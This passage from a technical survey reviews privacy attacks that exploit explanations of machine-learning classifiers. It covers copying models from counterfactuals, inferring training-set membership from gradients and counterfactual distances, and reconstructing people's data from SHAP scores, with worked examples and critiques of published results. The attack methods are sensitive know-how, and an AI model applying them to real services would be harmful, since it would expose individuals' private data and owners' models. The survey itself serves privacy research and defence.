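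| What the attacker knows about the population | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Has records from it | 89% | 94–95% |
| How each feature is distributed on its own | 86% | About 93% |
| Nothing beyond the allowed values | 82% | 84–86% |

Knowing the network's architecture made little difference. The attacker also chooses all the queries in advance and can therefore spread them over many accounts, so each batch looks like ordinary traffic.

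For comparison, the researchers trained a copy on labels alone, using 8,059 queries, and its fidelity was only 81%. This comparison probably exaggerates the value of the counterfactuals, because the label-only copy had probably learned almost nothing. It predicted people's true incomes with 76.1% accuracy, the same as guessing "$50,000 or less" for everyone in Adult. On COMPAS, a set of criminal records for predicting reoffending, the label-only copy's fidelity rose from 71% to 85% when the researchers tried several architectures and kept the best. The experiment is good evidence that the attack works, but it is a poor measure of how much more counterfactuals leak than labels alone.

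Wang and colleagues made a better comparison, starting every attack from the same number of records and running 100 repetitions at each size. On two artificial and three real datasets, attacks that used counterfactuals did better than those that used only predictions. The gap shrank as queries increased, because an attacker with enough labels can train a good copy of the model without counterfactuals.

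They also found a flaw in the earlier method. A copy trained on a query and its counterfactual tends to put its boundary halfway between them, but the true boundary is right beside the counterfactual. A copy of the bank's rule trained on (1, 1) and (1.36, 1.48) would have its boundary near (1.18, 1.24), so it would wrongly approve everyone whose total 3x₁ + 4x₂ is between 8.5 and 10.

In the DualCF attack, the attacker requests a counterfactual for a record, then requests the counterfactual of that counterfactual. The two counterfactuals lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary at similar distances, so a copy trained on the pair puts its boundary in about the right place. With few queries, copies made with DualCF, or with a variant that also trains on the original records, agreed with the target model more often than copies made with the other attacks on all five datasets. But DualCF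 needs two requests for each starting record, and the comparison appears to count only the starting records.

On the real datasets, when queries were few, copies trained on counterfactuals chosen by straight-line distance were also more accurate than copies trained on those chosen by absolute changes, which fits the theory for linear classifiers. The paper swaps the formulas for the two distances, but its explanation that counterfactuals based on absolute changes alter too few features makes sense only if straight-line distance gave the more accurate copies.

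DualCF fails if the service explains only refusals, because the approved input (1.36, 1.48) then gets no explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest this restriction as a defence. Dissanayake and Dutta designed an attack for this case. They train the copy to score counterfactuals at least 0.5, the approval threshold, with no penalty for higher scores, so training doesn't push the copy's boundary away from the counterfactuals. With 400 queries on four datasets, the earlier training method reached 89–92% fidelity on held-out records, and theirs reached 94–99%.

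For a linear classifier and straight-line distance, explaining only refusals does little to protect the model, because an attacker needs just one refusal. If the bank refuses a share v of random inputs, the probability of at least one refusal in n random queries is 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ. With v at 20%, ten random queries are enough 89% of the time. An attacker who submits an obviously hopeless application needs only one query.

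### Curved boundaries

Dissanayake and Dutta show that the touching-ball argument also works for classifiers with curved boundaries. Wherever the boundary is smooth, the nearest counterfactual in straight-line distance gives a point on the boundary and the tangent at that point, which is the flat surface that runs in the same direction as the boundary there.

If the approved inputs form a convex region, one without dents, the whole region lies on one side of each tangent, and a set of tangents encloses it in a flat-sided shape called a polytope. This polytope serves as the copy of the classifier. For a large number n of random queries, the expected share of inputs on which their outputs differ is of order n^(−2/(d−1)), where d is the number of input dimensions.

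With two features, ten times as many queries cut the error about a hundredfold. With 11 features, an attacker needs 32 times as many queries to halve the error, and with 21 features, 1,024 times as many. The error fell faster than this in simulations with spherical boundaries. Still, few real classifiers have convex approval regions, and an attacker needs more closely spaced queries when the region has dents.

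A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces, so one counterfactual on each piece would be enough. To estimate how many random queries this takes, the researchers divide the input space into small cells. If the boundary crosses k cells, the attacker recovers all of it with probability at least

1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ,

where v is now the smallest share of inputs whose nearest counterfactual falls in any one of those cells. With 1,000 cells and v = 0.001, the best value possible for that many cells, about 11,500 queries guarantee a 99% chance of success. The researchers have no exact way to calculate k and v for a given network. The formula helps explain why complicated boundaries are harder to copy, but it can't tell an owner how many queries would be enough to copy a particular model.

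### Exact copies of decision trees and forests

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a cut-off, so its boundary consists of flat pieces, each perpendicular to one feature's axis. A random forest has the same kind of boundary because it takes a vote among many trees. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack that uses this structure to copy such models exactly. The attack needs a service that accepts an input and a range for each feature, and returns the nearest input within those ranges that has a different label, or reports that none exists.

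The attack starts with the whole input space as one box and queries its centre. Any feature that differs between the centre and the returned counterfactual must have a cut-off at the counterfactual's value, so the attack splits the box there and repeats this on each part. When the service reports that a box contains no counterfactual, the whole box has one label, so the attack stops splitting it.

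Suppose a lender scales income and savings from 0 to 1 and approves anyone with income above 0.7 and savings above 0.4.

1. The centre, (0.5, 0.5), is a refusal, and its nearest counterfactual is at (0.7, 0.5). The attacker splits the space at income 0.7.
2. The lower-income box contains no counterfactual, so the lender refuses everyone in it.
3. In the higher-income box, the centre is (0.85, 0.5), an approval, and the counterfactual is at (0.85, 0.4). The attacker splits this box at savings 0.4.
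4. The part with lower savings has no counterfactual, so everyone in it gets a refusal.
5. The part with higher savings has none either, so everyone in it gets an approval.

Five queries recover the rule, one for each of the two splits and one for each of the three final boxes. In general, if feature i has sᵢ cut-offs, the attack needs at most

2(s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(s_d + 1) − 1

queries. The product is the number of boxes that all the cut-offs together could create, and there is always one split fewer than there are final boxes.

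The worst case grows very quickly with the number of features. With ten features and two cut-offs each, the attack can take up to 118,097 queries, while an attacker who already knew the tree and only wanted to confirm it might need as few as 41. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other attack that works by repeatedly splitting boxes has a better worst-case ratio between those two numbers, though a different kind of attack might.

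In practice their attack needed far fewer queries. On COMPAS, it copied forests of 5 to 100 trees exactly, with an average of 74 to 148 queries depending on the forest's size. The largest forests averaged more than 9,000 nodes, but many of those were redundant. COMPAS is also an easy case, since it has only five features, three of which are yes/no. For single trees, the attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than an older exact attack, although the advantage narrowed for large trees on the datasets with the most features.

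Every attack in these experiments used more than labels. The older exact attack needs the service to reveal which leaf of the tree each input reaches, and the others train on counterfactuals. The results therefore don't measure how much more counterfactuals leak than labels alone. In theory, though, counterfactuals clearly reveal more when features are continuous. An attacker who sees only labels can never rule out a small region with a different label that his queries have missed, but a reply that a box contains no counterfactual rules out any such region inside that box.

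### What real services return

Few public services would let callers choose any box of inputs and guarantee to return the nearest counterfactual inside it. If callers can't set the box, the service may return a counterfactual outside the region the attacker is examining. The attacker can then rule out other labels in a ball around the centre, but not in the region's corners.

Exact answers are also uncommon. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, describe exact counterfactuals for complex models as still hard to compute, and many tools return approximate ones. Forests are an exception, because the method in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) finds optimal counterfactuals for them within seconds. It can also restrict which changes the search allows. A lender could have good reasons to let customers set these limits, for example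 so that a customer can say how far her income could realistically rise. The more freely customers could set them, the closer the lender would come to offering the service that the tree attack needs.

Dissanayake and Dutta tested several practical kinds of counterfactual on a neural network trained on HELOC, a dataset on home-equity loan repayment. The table gives the fidelity of the copies on held-out records after 200 queries. The middle column is for copies trained with counterfactuals as ordinary labelled records, and the last is for copies trained with the researchers' own method.

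| Kind of counterfactual | Ordinary training | Training adapted to counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Near the query in straight-line distance | 93% | 96% |
| Near the query by sum of absolute changes | 94% | 96% |
| Some features fixed (DiCE) | 95% | 95% |
| Nearest real record with the better decision | 94% | 96% |
| Chosen to stay valid if the model changes | 93% | 95% |
| Generated to look realistic (C-CHVAE) | 78% | 82% |

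Most of these restrictions hardly affected the attack. All the methods except the first often returned inputs well inside the approval region, so approximate answers alone do not prevent copying. The choice between straight-line distance and absolute changes determines whether an attacker needs one query or about 100 to copy a linear classifier, but it made no visible difference to a copy trained on 200 queries. This choice matters most when the attacker wants an exact copy or has very few queries.

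The table has no row for labels alone, so we can't tell from it how much the counterfactuals contributed. A label-only copy might also have done well with 200 queries. Returning real records also gives an attacker samples of the population, and in the Adult experiment such knowledge raised fidelity by about ten percentage points. Counterfactuals can also put the people in the data at risk, because the distance to a counterfactual can be a clue to who was in the training set. Oksuz and colleagues report that generators with formal privacy guarantees brought fidelity back towards the level without counterfactuals.

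### Several counterfactuals at once

A single counterfactual may be useless to the person who gets it. An applicant who can't save more can't use (1, 1.75), but she might reach (2, 1) by earning more. Many tools therefore return several different options. DiCE, for example, searches for a set of inputs that are close to the original and have the desired label, and it favors sets with more variety.

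Offering several different options helps the applicant, but it also helps an attacker. Both (1, 1.75) and (2, 1) lie on the bank's boundary, and two points determine a line, so an attacker who gets both options in one reply can work out the whole rule. One option alone would not be enough. With 100 features, one reply is still enough if the bank lists, for each feature, the smallest change that would lead to approval on its own. Each change equals the shortfall in the score divided by the feature's weight, so the list reveals all the weights up to a common scale factor.

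Aïvodji and colleagues found that fidelity on the Adult dataset rose as the service returned more counterfactuals per query, up to seven. Some of that gain may come from extra data, since a single query that returns seven counterfactuals gives the attacker eight labelled records.

Khouna and colleagues found another sign that variety helps when they trained copies of trees and forests on counterfactuals in the ordinary way. DiCE's approximate counterfactuals often produced better copies than exact nearest ones, and they suggest this is because the approximate ones were more varied and did not all lie right beside the boundary. An exact counterfactual also proves that nothing closer has a different label, but only an attack designed to use that fact, like theirs on trees, gains from it.

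## Inferring who was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data, whereas copying the bank's rule reveals nothing about the customers whose records trained it.

### Why training records look different

Training adjusts a model to do well on the training records, so it usually does somewhat better on them than on new records from the same population. Its loss, a measure of how wrong its output is, tends to be lower on members (records in the training data) than on non-members. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) explain that training also pushes the decision boundary away from the training records, so members tend to be farther from it. An organisation that estimates local disagreement from its own training records will therefore tend to underestimate it.

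The effect is larger when the model can adapt more closely to individual records. One applicant among thousands hardly moves the bank's line, which has only two weights and a threshold, but a large neural network can bend its boundary around a single record. Membership inference works best on models that overfit, meaning they do much better on training records than on new ones.

An attacker who sees the model's probabilities and knows the true label can calculate the loss without seeing an explanation. Explanations add to the risk if they contain information that the outputs do not, or if the service otherwise returns only labels.

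### Measuring a membership attack

Most attacks give each record a score and label it a member if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

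An attack can leak serious information even when its AUC is close to the 0.5 of random guessing. If an attack recognises 1% of members with certainty and scores everyone else at random, its AUC is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, but out of 10,000 members it identifies 100 without wrongly flagging any non-members. Another attack might flag 65% of members and 35% of non-members, with no indication of which answers are more reliable. Its AUC is higher, at 0.65, but if half the candidates are members, 35% of those it flags are non-members.

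Researchers also report the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, usually 1% or 0.1%. Random guessing would identify the same percentage of members. This measure helps assess the threat from an attacker who needs to identify only a few members reliably, such as a blackmailer.

Even this measure makes attacks look more accurate than they are when members are rare. Most experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members. With 500 of each, an attack that finds 5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate flags 25 members and 5 non-members, so most of the people it flags are members. If only one candidate in 100 is a member, the same attack on 10,000 people flags 5 members and 99 non-members.

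### The size and variance of the explanation

Suppose the bank explains the probability of approval, p, with its gradient, which is p(1 − p) × (3, 4). For an applicant with p = 0.8 the gradient is (0.48, 0.64), and for one with p = 0.99 it is about (0.03, 0.04). A confident prediction has a small gradient because small changes to the applicant's data barely affect it.

Shokri and colleagues turn this into an attack that classifies a record as a member of the training data if the variance of its explanation is below a threshold. They define the variance as the sum of the squared differences between the explanation's entries and their mean. The variance is 0.0128 for the first applicant and about 0.00005 for the second.

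In this example, an attacker who already sees the probability learns nothing more from the explanation, because p determines the gradient's length, but the explanation would help an attacker who sees only the label. If the bank explained its raw score instead, the gradient would be (3, 4) for everyone and would reveal nothing about membership. A neural network's gradient also depends on the shape of the model near the record, so it can contain information that the probability does not.

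Shokri and colleagues found that gradients leaked significant membership information. Integrated gradients leaked less, and SmoothGrad was even more resistant. The researchers attributed SmoothGrad's resistance to its noisy inputs, which are unlike real data and may also make the explanation less faithful to the model.

The relationship between explanation variance and membership depended heavily on the number of features. On artificial data with few features, there was no relationship, and even attacks that used the loss failed, because the data were so dense that members and non-members were equally likely to be near the decision boundary. The relationship grew stronger with more features, then weakened once there were so many that the model failed to learn.

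Liu and colleagues later tested whether such explanations help an attacker who already has the model's outputs. They trained an attack using each image's loss and whole explanation, and compared it with an older attack that used only outputs. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, explanations raised the AUC from 0.72 to between 0.78 and 0.84, depending on the explanation method. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where an attack flags only the images it is most confident were members, the new attack found 0.3–0.6% of members and the older one found 0.5%.

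Some images are so easy that any model classifies them confidently, whether or not it trained on them, so an attack that uses a single threshold mistakes them for members. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes an attack that instead runs a likelihood-ratio test for each image. The attacker trains shadow models, which imitate the target, on other data from the same population, and adds the image to the training data of some but not others. The attacker records the explanation's variance in both groups, fits a normal distribution to each, and calculates how much more likely the target's variance is under the first distribution than under the second.

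The researchers fine-tuned image classifiers and explained their decisions by multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient. They also tried the test with the sum of the absolute values in the explanation instead of the variance. Each cell in the table gives the AUC, then the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Images | One threshold on variance | Likelihood ratio, variance | Likelihood ratio, total size |
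|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.559; 1.1% | 0.613; 12.0% | 0.639; 15.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.655; 1.6% | 0.671; 12.1% | 0.716; 13.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.545; 1.0% | 0.586; 5.7% | 0.603; 6.5% |
| Food 101 | 0.511; 1.1% | 0.517; 2.3% | 0.780; 31.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the likelihood-ratio test on variance barely changed the AUC but found more than seven times as many members at the low false-positive rate. The kind of explanation also affected the results. With an approximation to SHAP, the test on total size found only 2.7% of members on CIFAR-100 and 3.3% on CIFAR-10.

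Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the loss for CIFAR-10. It identified 9.5% of members, compared with 15.6% for the explanation's total size, even though the explanation attack did not need the true labels. This is strong evidence that gradient-based explanations contain information about membership. It does not measure marginal leakage, because they did not combine the loss with the explanation, and the information in the two may largely overlap.

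### The distance to the counterfactual

A counterfactual lets the attacker measure an applicant's distance from the decision boundary more directly. If the bank returns the nearest counterfactual, its distance from the applicant equals her distance from the boundary. People in the training data should be farther from the boundary than other people.

Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this with an attacker who gets one refused record and one counterfactual for it. The attacker sees no scores and does not need the true label. The simpler version of the attack calls the record a member if the distance exceeds a threshold. The likelihood-ratio version again compares the record with itself:

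1. The attacker trains shadow models on other records from the population.
2. He gets a counterfactual for the target record from each one. The distances show what is normal when a model has not seen the record.
3. He fits a normal distribution to the logarithms of those distances.
4. He calls the record a member if the real distance is unusually large. For a 1% false-positive rate, it must exceed 99% of the fitted distribution.

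If that limit were 0.55 for the applicant at (1, 1), her distance of 0.6 would mark her as a member. The test uses only models trained without the record, so the attacker can train them once and reuse them for every target. The paper's printed algorithm reverses the last step, labeling distant records as non-members, but the accompanying argument follows the rule given here.

The targets were neural networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, each trained on 5,000 records. The researchers found counterfactuals with three methods: the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues, a random search around the input, and C-CHVAE, which uses a generative model to produce realistic records. The table gives results for the likelihood-ratio attack, in the same format as before.

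| Dataset | Gradient search | Random search | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.499; 1.6% | 0.510; 1.0% | 0.507; 1.3% |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 0.583; 1.4% | 0.503; 3.7% | 0.679; 5.1% |
| Diabetes (hospital readmission) | 0.505; 1.1% | 0.505; 1.6% | No counterfactuals found |

The attack performed about as well as guessing on Adult and Diabetes. On HELOC with random search, its AUC was also close to chance, but it found nearly four times as many members as guessing would.

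The best result, an AUC of 0.679 with 5.13% of members found, came from reversing the rule. With C-CHVAE, members were closer to their counterfactuals than non-members were. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest this is because generative models tend to produce records that resemble their training data, and this effect outweighs that of the boundary moving away. An attacker would have to know which version of the rule to use, but could find out by testing their own model.

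Tests on artificial data helped explain the variation. With logistic regression, the attack improved as the number of features grew from 100 into the thousands. For neural networks trained on 50 features, adding capacity made no difference to the attack, but with 150 features it greatly strengthened it. On the largest network, the likelihood-ratio attack beat a similar attack that used the loss. The real datasets all had fewer than 50 features, which may be why most leaked little. These tests show what a counterfactual leaks on its own, since the researchers did not combine it with the model's outputs.

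*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who combine predicted probabilities with information from counterfactuals. Oksuz and colleagues report that adding counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77% on EEG data (recordings of brain activity). The share of training-set members it found rose by the same amount.

This is a large marginal effect, but it is an average, so it is weak evidence that the attack can confidently identify individual members. If half the test records were members, accuracy and recall of 77% imply that the attack also flagged 23% of non-members. At these rates, in a population where one person in 100 was a member, about 97% of the people flagged would be non-members.

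### How confidence falls when marked features change

The third kind of signal requires more queries. Liu and colleagues alter the pixels that an attribution marks as important or unimportant and measure how the model's confidence changes. They replace each chosen pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so that the image still looks natural and a fall in confidence reflects lost information. They repeat this for growing shares of the image, once starting with the most important pixels and once with the least important. They use a statistical test to pick the measurements that best separate members from non-members in a shadow model. A neural network then combines these with the loss and the image's class to predict membership.

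The attack relies on models depending more heavily on key parts of the images they trained on. Removing those parts therefore lowers the model's confidence more for training images (members) than for other images. This can distinguish members from non-members even when their losses are too similar to do so. Among images with a loss below 0.01, all of which the model classifies correctly and with near certainty, confidence still fell faster for members.

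The table gives the AUC of this attack and of the version that alters patches of similar pixels instead.

| Images | Without explanations | With explanations (range over seven methods) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.932–0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.683 | 0.702–0.729 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.804 | 0.820–0.882 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.600 | 0.682–0.713 |

The explanations therefore contribute almost nothing to the high AUC on CIFAR-100. The range of 0.915 to 0.931 that Oksuz and colleagues cite for this dataset comes from the test that used explanations from a shadow model instead of the target model.

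Whether explanations helped the attack more on the traffic signs or on CIFAR-100 also depends on the metric. On the traffic signs, adding Grad-CAM heat maps raised the AUC by 0.08 but barely changed the share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate. On CIFAR-100, the AUC hardly moved, but that share rose by about one percentage point. Liu and colleagues got a similar estimate of the heat maps' effect on CIFAR-100 when they altered pixels in random order and kept the rest of the attack the same. That version found 3.4% of members, against 5.0% with the heat maps.

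Explanations helped less when the attack was already stronger. One strong attack trains many shadow models to estimate how confident a model should be about each image if it has or hasn't trained on it. With 16 shadow models, the attack identified 1.1% of CIFAR-10 training images at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and adding the explanation-guided measurements raised this to 2.6%. With 256 models, they raised it from 7.2% to 8.3%. These measurements also involve extra queries, so the explanations alone don't account for the gains.

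The attack still worked when the attacker trained the shadow models on somewhat different data. With images from another source, the share of CIFAR-10 members found fell only from 1.2% to 1.0%.

Attackers can use a similar idea when the service returns neither scores nor explanations. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Ma and others in which the attacker independently works out which features matter, then checks how consistently the service labels altered copies of the image. With at most 500 queries per record, the attack identified some members with high confidence. But it selected records that looked especially vulnerable, so its success rate does not apply to the whole training set.

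### Which explanation methods leak most

Liu and colleagues tested seven explanation methods and found that the more accurate ones tended to leak more. They measured accuracy by how much the model's performance fell when they removed the pixels that each method ranked highest. SmoothGrad was the most accurate and also enabled the strongest attack, which identified 5.2% of CIFAR-100 members, compared with 4.3% for LIME and VarGrad. Shokri and colleagues had found SmoothGrad relatively safe, but their attack used only the explanation's variance.

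Ben Hmida and colleagues made the broadest comparison, in *DeepLeak*. They tested 15 methods with default settings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB:

- eight based on gradients, including saliency maps, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad
- three that alter the input, including SHAP
- Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, which use the network's internal features
- LIME, and ProtoDash, which explains a decision by showing representative examples

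The attack uses only the explanation, without the predicted label or confidence. It therefore shows that explanations contain membership information by themselves, but not how much they would add for an attacker who also has those outputs.

The headline increase of 74.9% over the attack by Liu and colleagues is a maximum, not an average. A relative increase of that size could raise the share of members found from 1% to 1.7% or from 40% to 70%, which are very different risks.

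Oksuz and colleagues trace leakage to three properties of an explanation: whether it concentrates on a few features, whether it contains extreme gradient values, and how much it changes when the input changes slightly. They conclude that such properties predict leakage better than the type of explanation method does. This makes sense if leakage comes from details specific to a single record, which averaging tends to obscure. They also used these properties to choose defences to test, such as clipping extreme values and adding noise.

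Explanations that show influential training records can reveal membership without any statistical analysis. Shokri and colleagues found that such methods frequently return a training record as the explanation of its own prediction, so someone who submits a record and gets it back knows it was in the training data. Unusual records influence more predictions, which leaves people from minority groups more exposed. Repeated queries can also recover much of the training set.

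A global surrogate can also overfit and leak information about membership. Oksuz and colleagues report that, in work by Naretto and others, attacks on a published surrogate revealed more about membership than attacks on the original classifier did.

### Counterfactuals collected from other people

The attacks described so far require the attacker to submit the target's record, so a service can make them harder by limiting queries. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, study an attacker who never contacts the service. This attacker has only counterfactuals that the service gave to other people and 500 reference records from the same population.

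The researchers treat the collection as synthetic data, meaning artificial records made to resemble a real dataset, for which several membership attacks already exist. The simplest measures the distance from the target record to the nearest counterfactual, and another counts the counterfactuals within a fixed radius. Others compare how common counterfactuals and reference records are near the target, since many counterfactuals where reference records are scarce suggest that a training record drew them there. One trains a classifier to tell counterfactuals from reference records and applies it to the target. Babaei and colleagues combined six types of attack because an attacker who knows nothing about the generator cannot tell which will work best.

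They trained models on 60% of each dataset and generated up to 10,000 counterfactuals for people outside the training set. They used four generators. NICE starts from the nearest real record with the other decision and copies its feature values into the input until the decision changes. One version of DiCE returns real training records, and another searches by gradient. SCFE is Wachter and colleagues' gradient search. The table gives the AUC of the combined attack, averaged over five runs.

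| Dataset (records) | NICE | DiCE, training records | DiCE, gradient | SCFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172) | 0.615 | 0.624 | 0.602 | 0.694 |
| HELOC (10,000) | 0.515 | 0.534 | 0.491 | 0.495 |
| Adult (48,842) | 0.514 | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| ACS income (199,665) | 0.511 | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.513 |

The attack worked on COMPAS, the criminal-records dataset, but was close to guessing on most of the others. Babaei and colleagues conclude that realistic counterfactuals, from NICE and the first version of DiCE, leak more, while the two gradient searches leave the attacker near chance. The HELOC results support this, but the highest AUC in the table came from SCFE, one of the gradient searches, on COMPAS.

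The COMPAS figures may also overstate the leakage. The dataset has few features, so many people share a profile, and each counterfactual from the first version of DiCE matched 3.5 training records on average. The researchers made sure that no non-member matched a training record, so the non-members have unusual profiles. The members include people with common profiles, who are close to records in almost any sample from that population. An attack can exploit this difference even if the model has memorised nothing.

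SCFE's result fits this explanation. Its counterfactuals on COMPAS were an average of 0.014 away from the original inputs, compared with 0.19 to 0.82 for the other generators, so they were almost copies of records the model had never seen. Running the attack on those original records instead would show how much of the 0.694 came from the counterfactuals.

Babaei and colleagues also compared their attack with the likelihood-ratio attack on counterfactual distance, and theirs had the higher AUC in 15 of 16 combinations. The comparison may be unfair to the older attack, because their description of it repeats the reversed rule from the 2022 paper. If their code also reversed the rule, that could explain why the older attack's AUC was below 0.5 in 12 of the 16 combinations. However, most of those 12 values were so close to 0.5 that switching the rule's direction would change them little.

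A low AUC can be misleading because an attack can score poorly even when the explanations reveal training records directly. On ACS income, nearly every counterfactual from the version of DiCE that returns training records was a real person's record from the training data, yet the AUC was 0.510. The training set had about 120,000 records and the attacker collected at most 10,000 counterfactuals, so he could have seen at most about 8% of the records. Even if he recognised all of those and guessed about the rest, the AUC would be only 0.54.

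Combining the attacks also weakened the clearest signal. The next table covers only this version of DiCE. It compares the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate by the combined attack and by the attack that measures the distance to the nearest counterfactual.

| Dataset | Combined attack | Distance to nearest counterfactual | AUC of the distance attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1.2% | 22.6% | 0.660 |
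| HELOC | 4.7% | 14.8% | 0.546 |
| Adult | 3.1% | 8.2% | 0.547 |
| ACS income | 1.7% | 4.8% | 0.507 |

A distance of zero means the person's record is in the collection. If the attacker knows that the service returns training records, and the record is detailed enough to belong to only one person, the match proves that the person was in the training data. The other attacks give the match less weight by combining it with weaker evidence. Babaei and colleagues warn that a failed membership attack does not guarantee privacy. In this case, the service has already given strangers complete training records, however well the attack performs.

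## Reconstructing personal data from explanations

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker lacks some or all of a person's record and tries to infer the missing data from the explanation, whereas in a membership attack, the attacker has the complete record and tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. The victim of reconstruction may be someone in the training data or the person who received the explained decision. Oksuz and colleagues stress that the person who received the decision is at risk even if the model never trained on their record, because the explanation is calculated from their data.

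### Working back from SHAP scores

Suppose a thief opens the refused applicant's letter. It gives her SHAP scores, −3 for income and −4 for savings, but not the income and savings themselves. In a linear model, switching feature i from its baseline value to hers changes the score by the same amount whatever the other features are. Her exact SHAP score is therefore

sᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight, xᵢ is her value and mᵢ is the baseline, here the average applicant's value. Rearranging gives xᵢ = mᵢ + sᵢ/wᵢ. With weights of 3 and 4 and averages of 2 and 2, her income is 2 − 3/3 = 1 and her savings are 2 − 4/4 = 1.

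Someone who knew only the averages would guess (2, 2) and be wrong by 1 on each feature. Someone who knew the model and her overall score of −3 could work out only that 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 7, which (2, 0.25) also satisfies. The SHAP scores separate the two features' contributions to that total, so each feature's value can be worked out.

The thief doesn't need to know the weights or averages in advance. As shown earlier, he can work out a linear model's weights from the SHAP scores for two well-chosen inputs of his own, however many features the model has, and then calculate the averages.

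A feature with zero weight stays hidden, because its SHAP score is zero for everyone. Rounding also protects features with small weights. If the bank rounds SHAP scores to whole numbers, the thief can still find the applicant's income to within 0.17, but if income had a weight of 0.1, he could find it only to within 5.

Other explanations of the same decision differ in how much they reveal about her. The input gradient is (3, 4) for every applicant, so it reveals no personal data. LIME's weights are also about the same for everyone when it fits the raw values, but its default reports for tabular data include the range that each value falls in. A counterfactual letter that tells her to keep her income at 1 and raise her savings to 1.75 reveals her exact income.

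### Tests on commercial services

Most deployed models are not linear, and services usually approximate Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, tested whether reconstruction still works under these conditions. They put their own models on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure and ran IBM's explanation toolkit locally. Their attacker can query the model and has another person's Shapley values, but not that person's data.

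In one version of the attack, the attacker also has records from the same population. He sends them to the service, collects the explanations and trains a small neural network to turn explanations back into records. With 100 queries, the average reconstruction error was about 10% of a feature's range.

In the other version, the attacker knows nothing about the population and sends random inputs. To estimate the victim's income, he finds the random inputs whose Shapley values for income are closest to hers, then averages their incomes. If those incomes span more than 40% of the possible range, he makes no estimate. The method works when a feature's Shapley value rises or falls steadily with the feature.

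With 100 random inputs, the average error was 14% on the features the attacker could estimate. Across four datasets and four types of model, the attacker could estimate between 28% and 95% of the features. Luo and colleagues call this share the success rate, but it counts every feature the attacker estimated, accurately or not.

One study compared reconstruction from three kinds of attribution for a neural network trained on the Adult census data. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a baseline input. All features range from 0 to 1.

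| What the attacker uses | Average error |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.077 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.153 |
| LIME | 0.188 |
| The values of a random person from the population | 0.193 |

Copying a random person's values is a weak baseline, since always guessing the median is at least as good. The gap between two people is never more than the sum of their gaps from the median, so guessing the median must give an error of at least 0.097, half the error from copying a random person. The Shapley attack, with an error of 0.077, therefore beats the median guess too, though the attacks on DeepLIFT and LIME may not.

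Luo and colleagues compared their attacks only with random guesses, so the results don't show how much an attacker could recover from predictions alone.

The features that matter most to the model are the most exposed, as in the linear case. In artificial data where 3 of 12 features determined the class, the average error was 0.04 to 0.06 for those three and 0.12 to 0.13 for the rest. Random forests and boosted trees leaked less than neural networks. Extra queries helped little. For a neural network trained on credit-card data, going from 100 to 1,600 queries reduced the error by only 0.03 for the attacker with records and 0.05 for the one without.

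### Exact and approximate recovery

Toma and Kikuchi, in *Evaluation of Feature Inference Risk from Explainable AI metrics*, prove that an attacker can recover feature values exactly from explanations of a linear model if he uses linear regression and has more records than there are features. The proof divides by each weight, so it requires that no weight is zero. In an example with four features and five records, linear regression recovered every value. A decision tree trained on the same explanations had an average error of 1.00 on values mostly between −1 and 2.

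They then attacked five types of model on three real datasets, using 100 to 1,600 records. Linear models leaked most. Shapley values leaked more than LIME at every size, and attacks using either one did better than random guesses.

Some error remained for linear models when the attacker had few records. Toma and Kikuchi attribute it to the approximation of Shapley values, but their own proof suggests another cause. In a linear model, a feature contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which features are switched, so sampling only some of the orders creates no error if the baseline is fixed. The attack in these experiments appears to have used a neural network, which may have needed more data than linear regression.

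A high success rate can also be misleading. Toma and Kikuchi (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Record Reconstruction Risk from DPGD-Explain Model Explanations*, attacked explanations of film-review classifications. Each review was a list of 500 yes/no features showing which common words it contained. Adding noise to the explanations raised the share of features that the attack got right, but they suggest this was because the attack had learned to answer "absent" almost every time, which is usually correct. In one example, the attack's AUC fell from 0.72 without noise to 0.57 with it.

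### Rebuilding images from heat maps

For a linear image classifier with a black baseline image, each pixel's SHAP score is its weight times its brightness. An attacker who knows the weights can therefore calculate the brightness of every pixel with a non-zero weight. A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, so the attacker trains a second network on their own images to reconstruct pictures from explanations.

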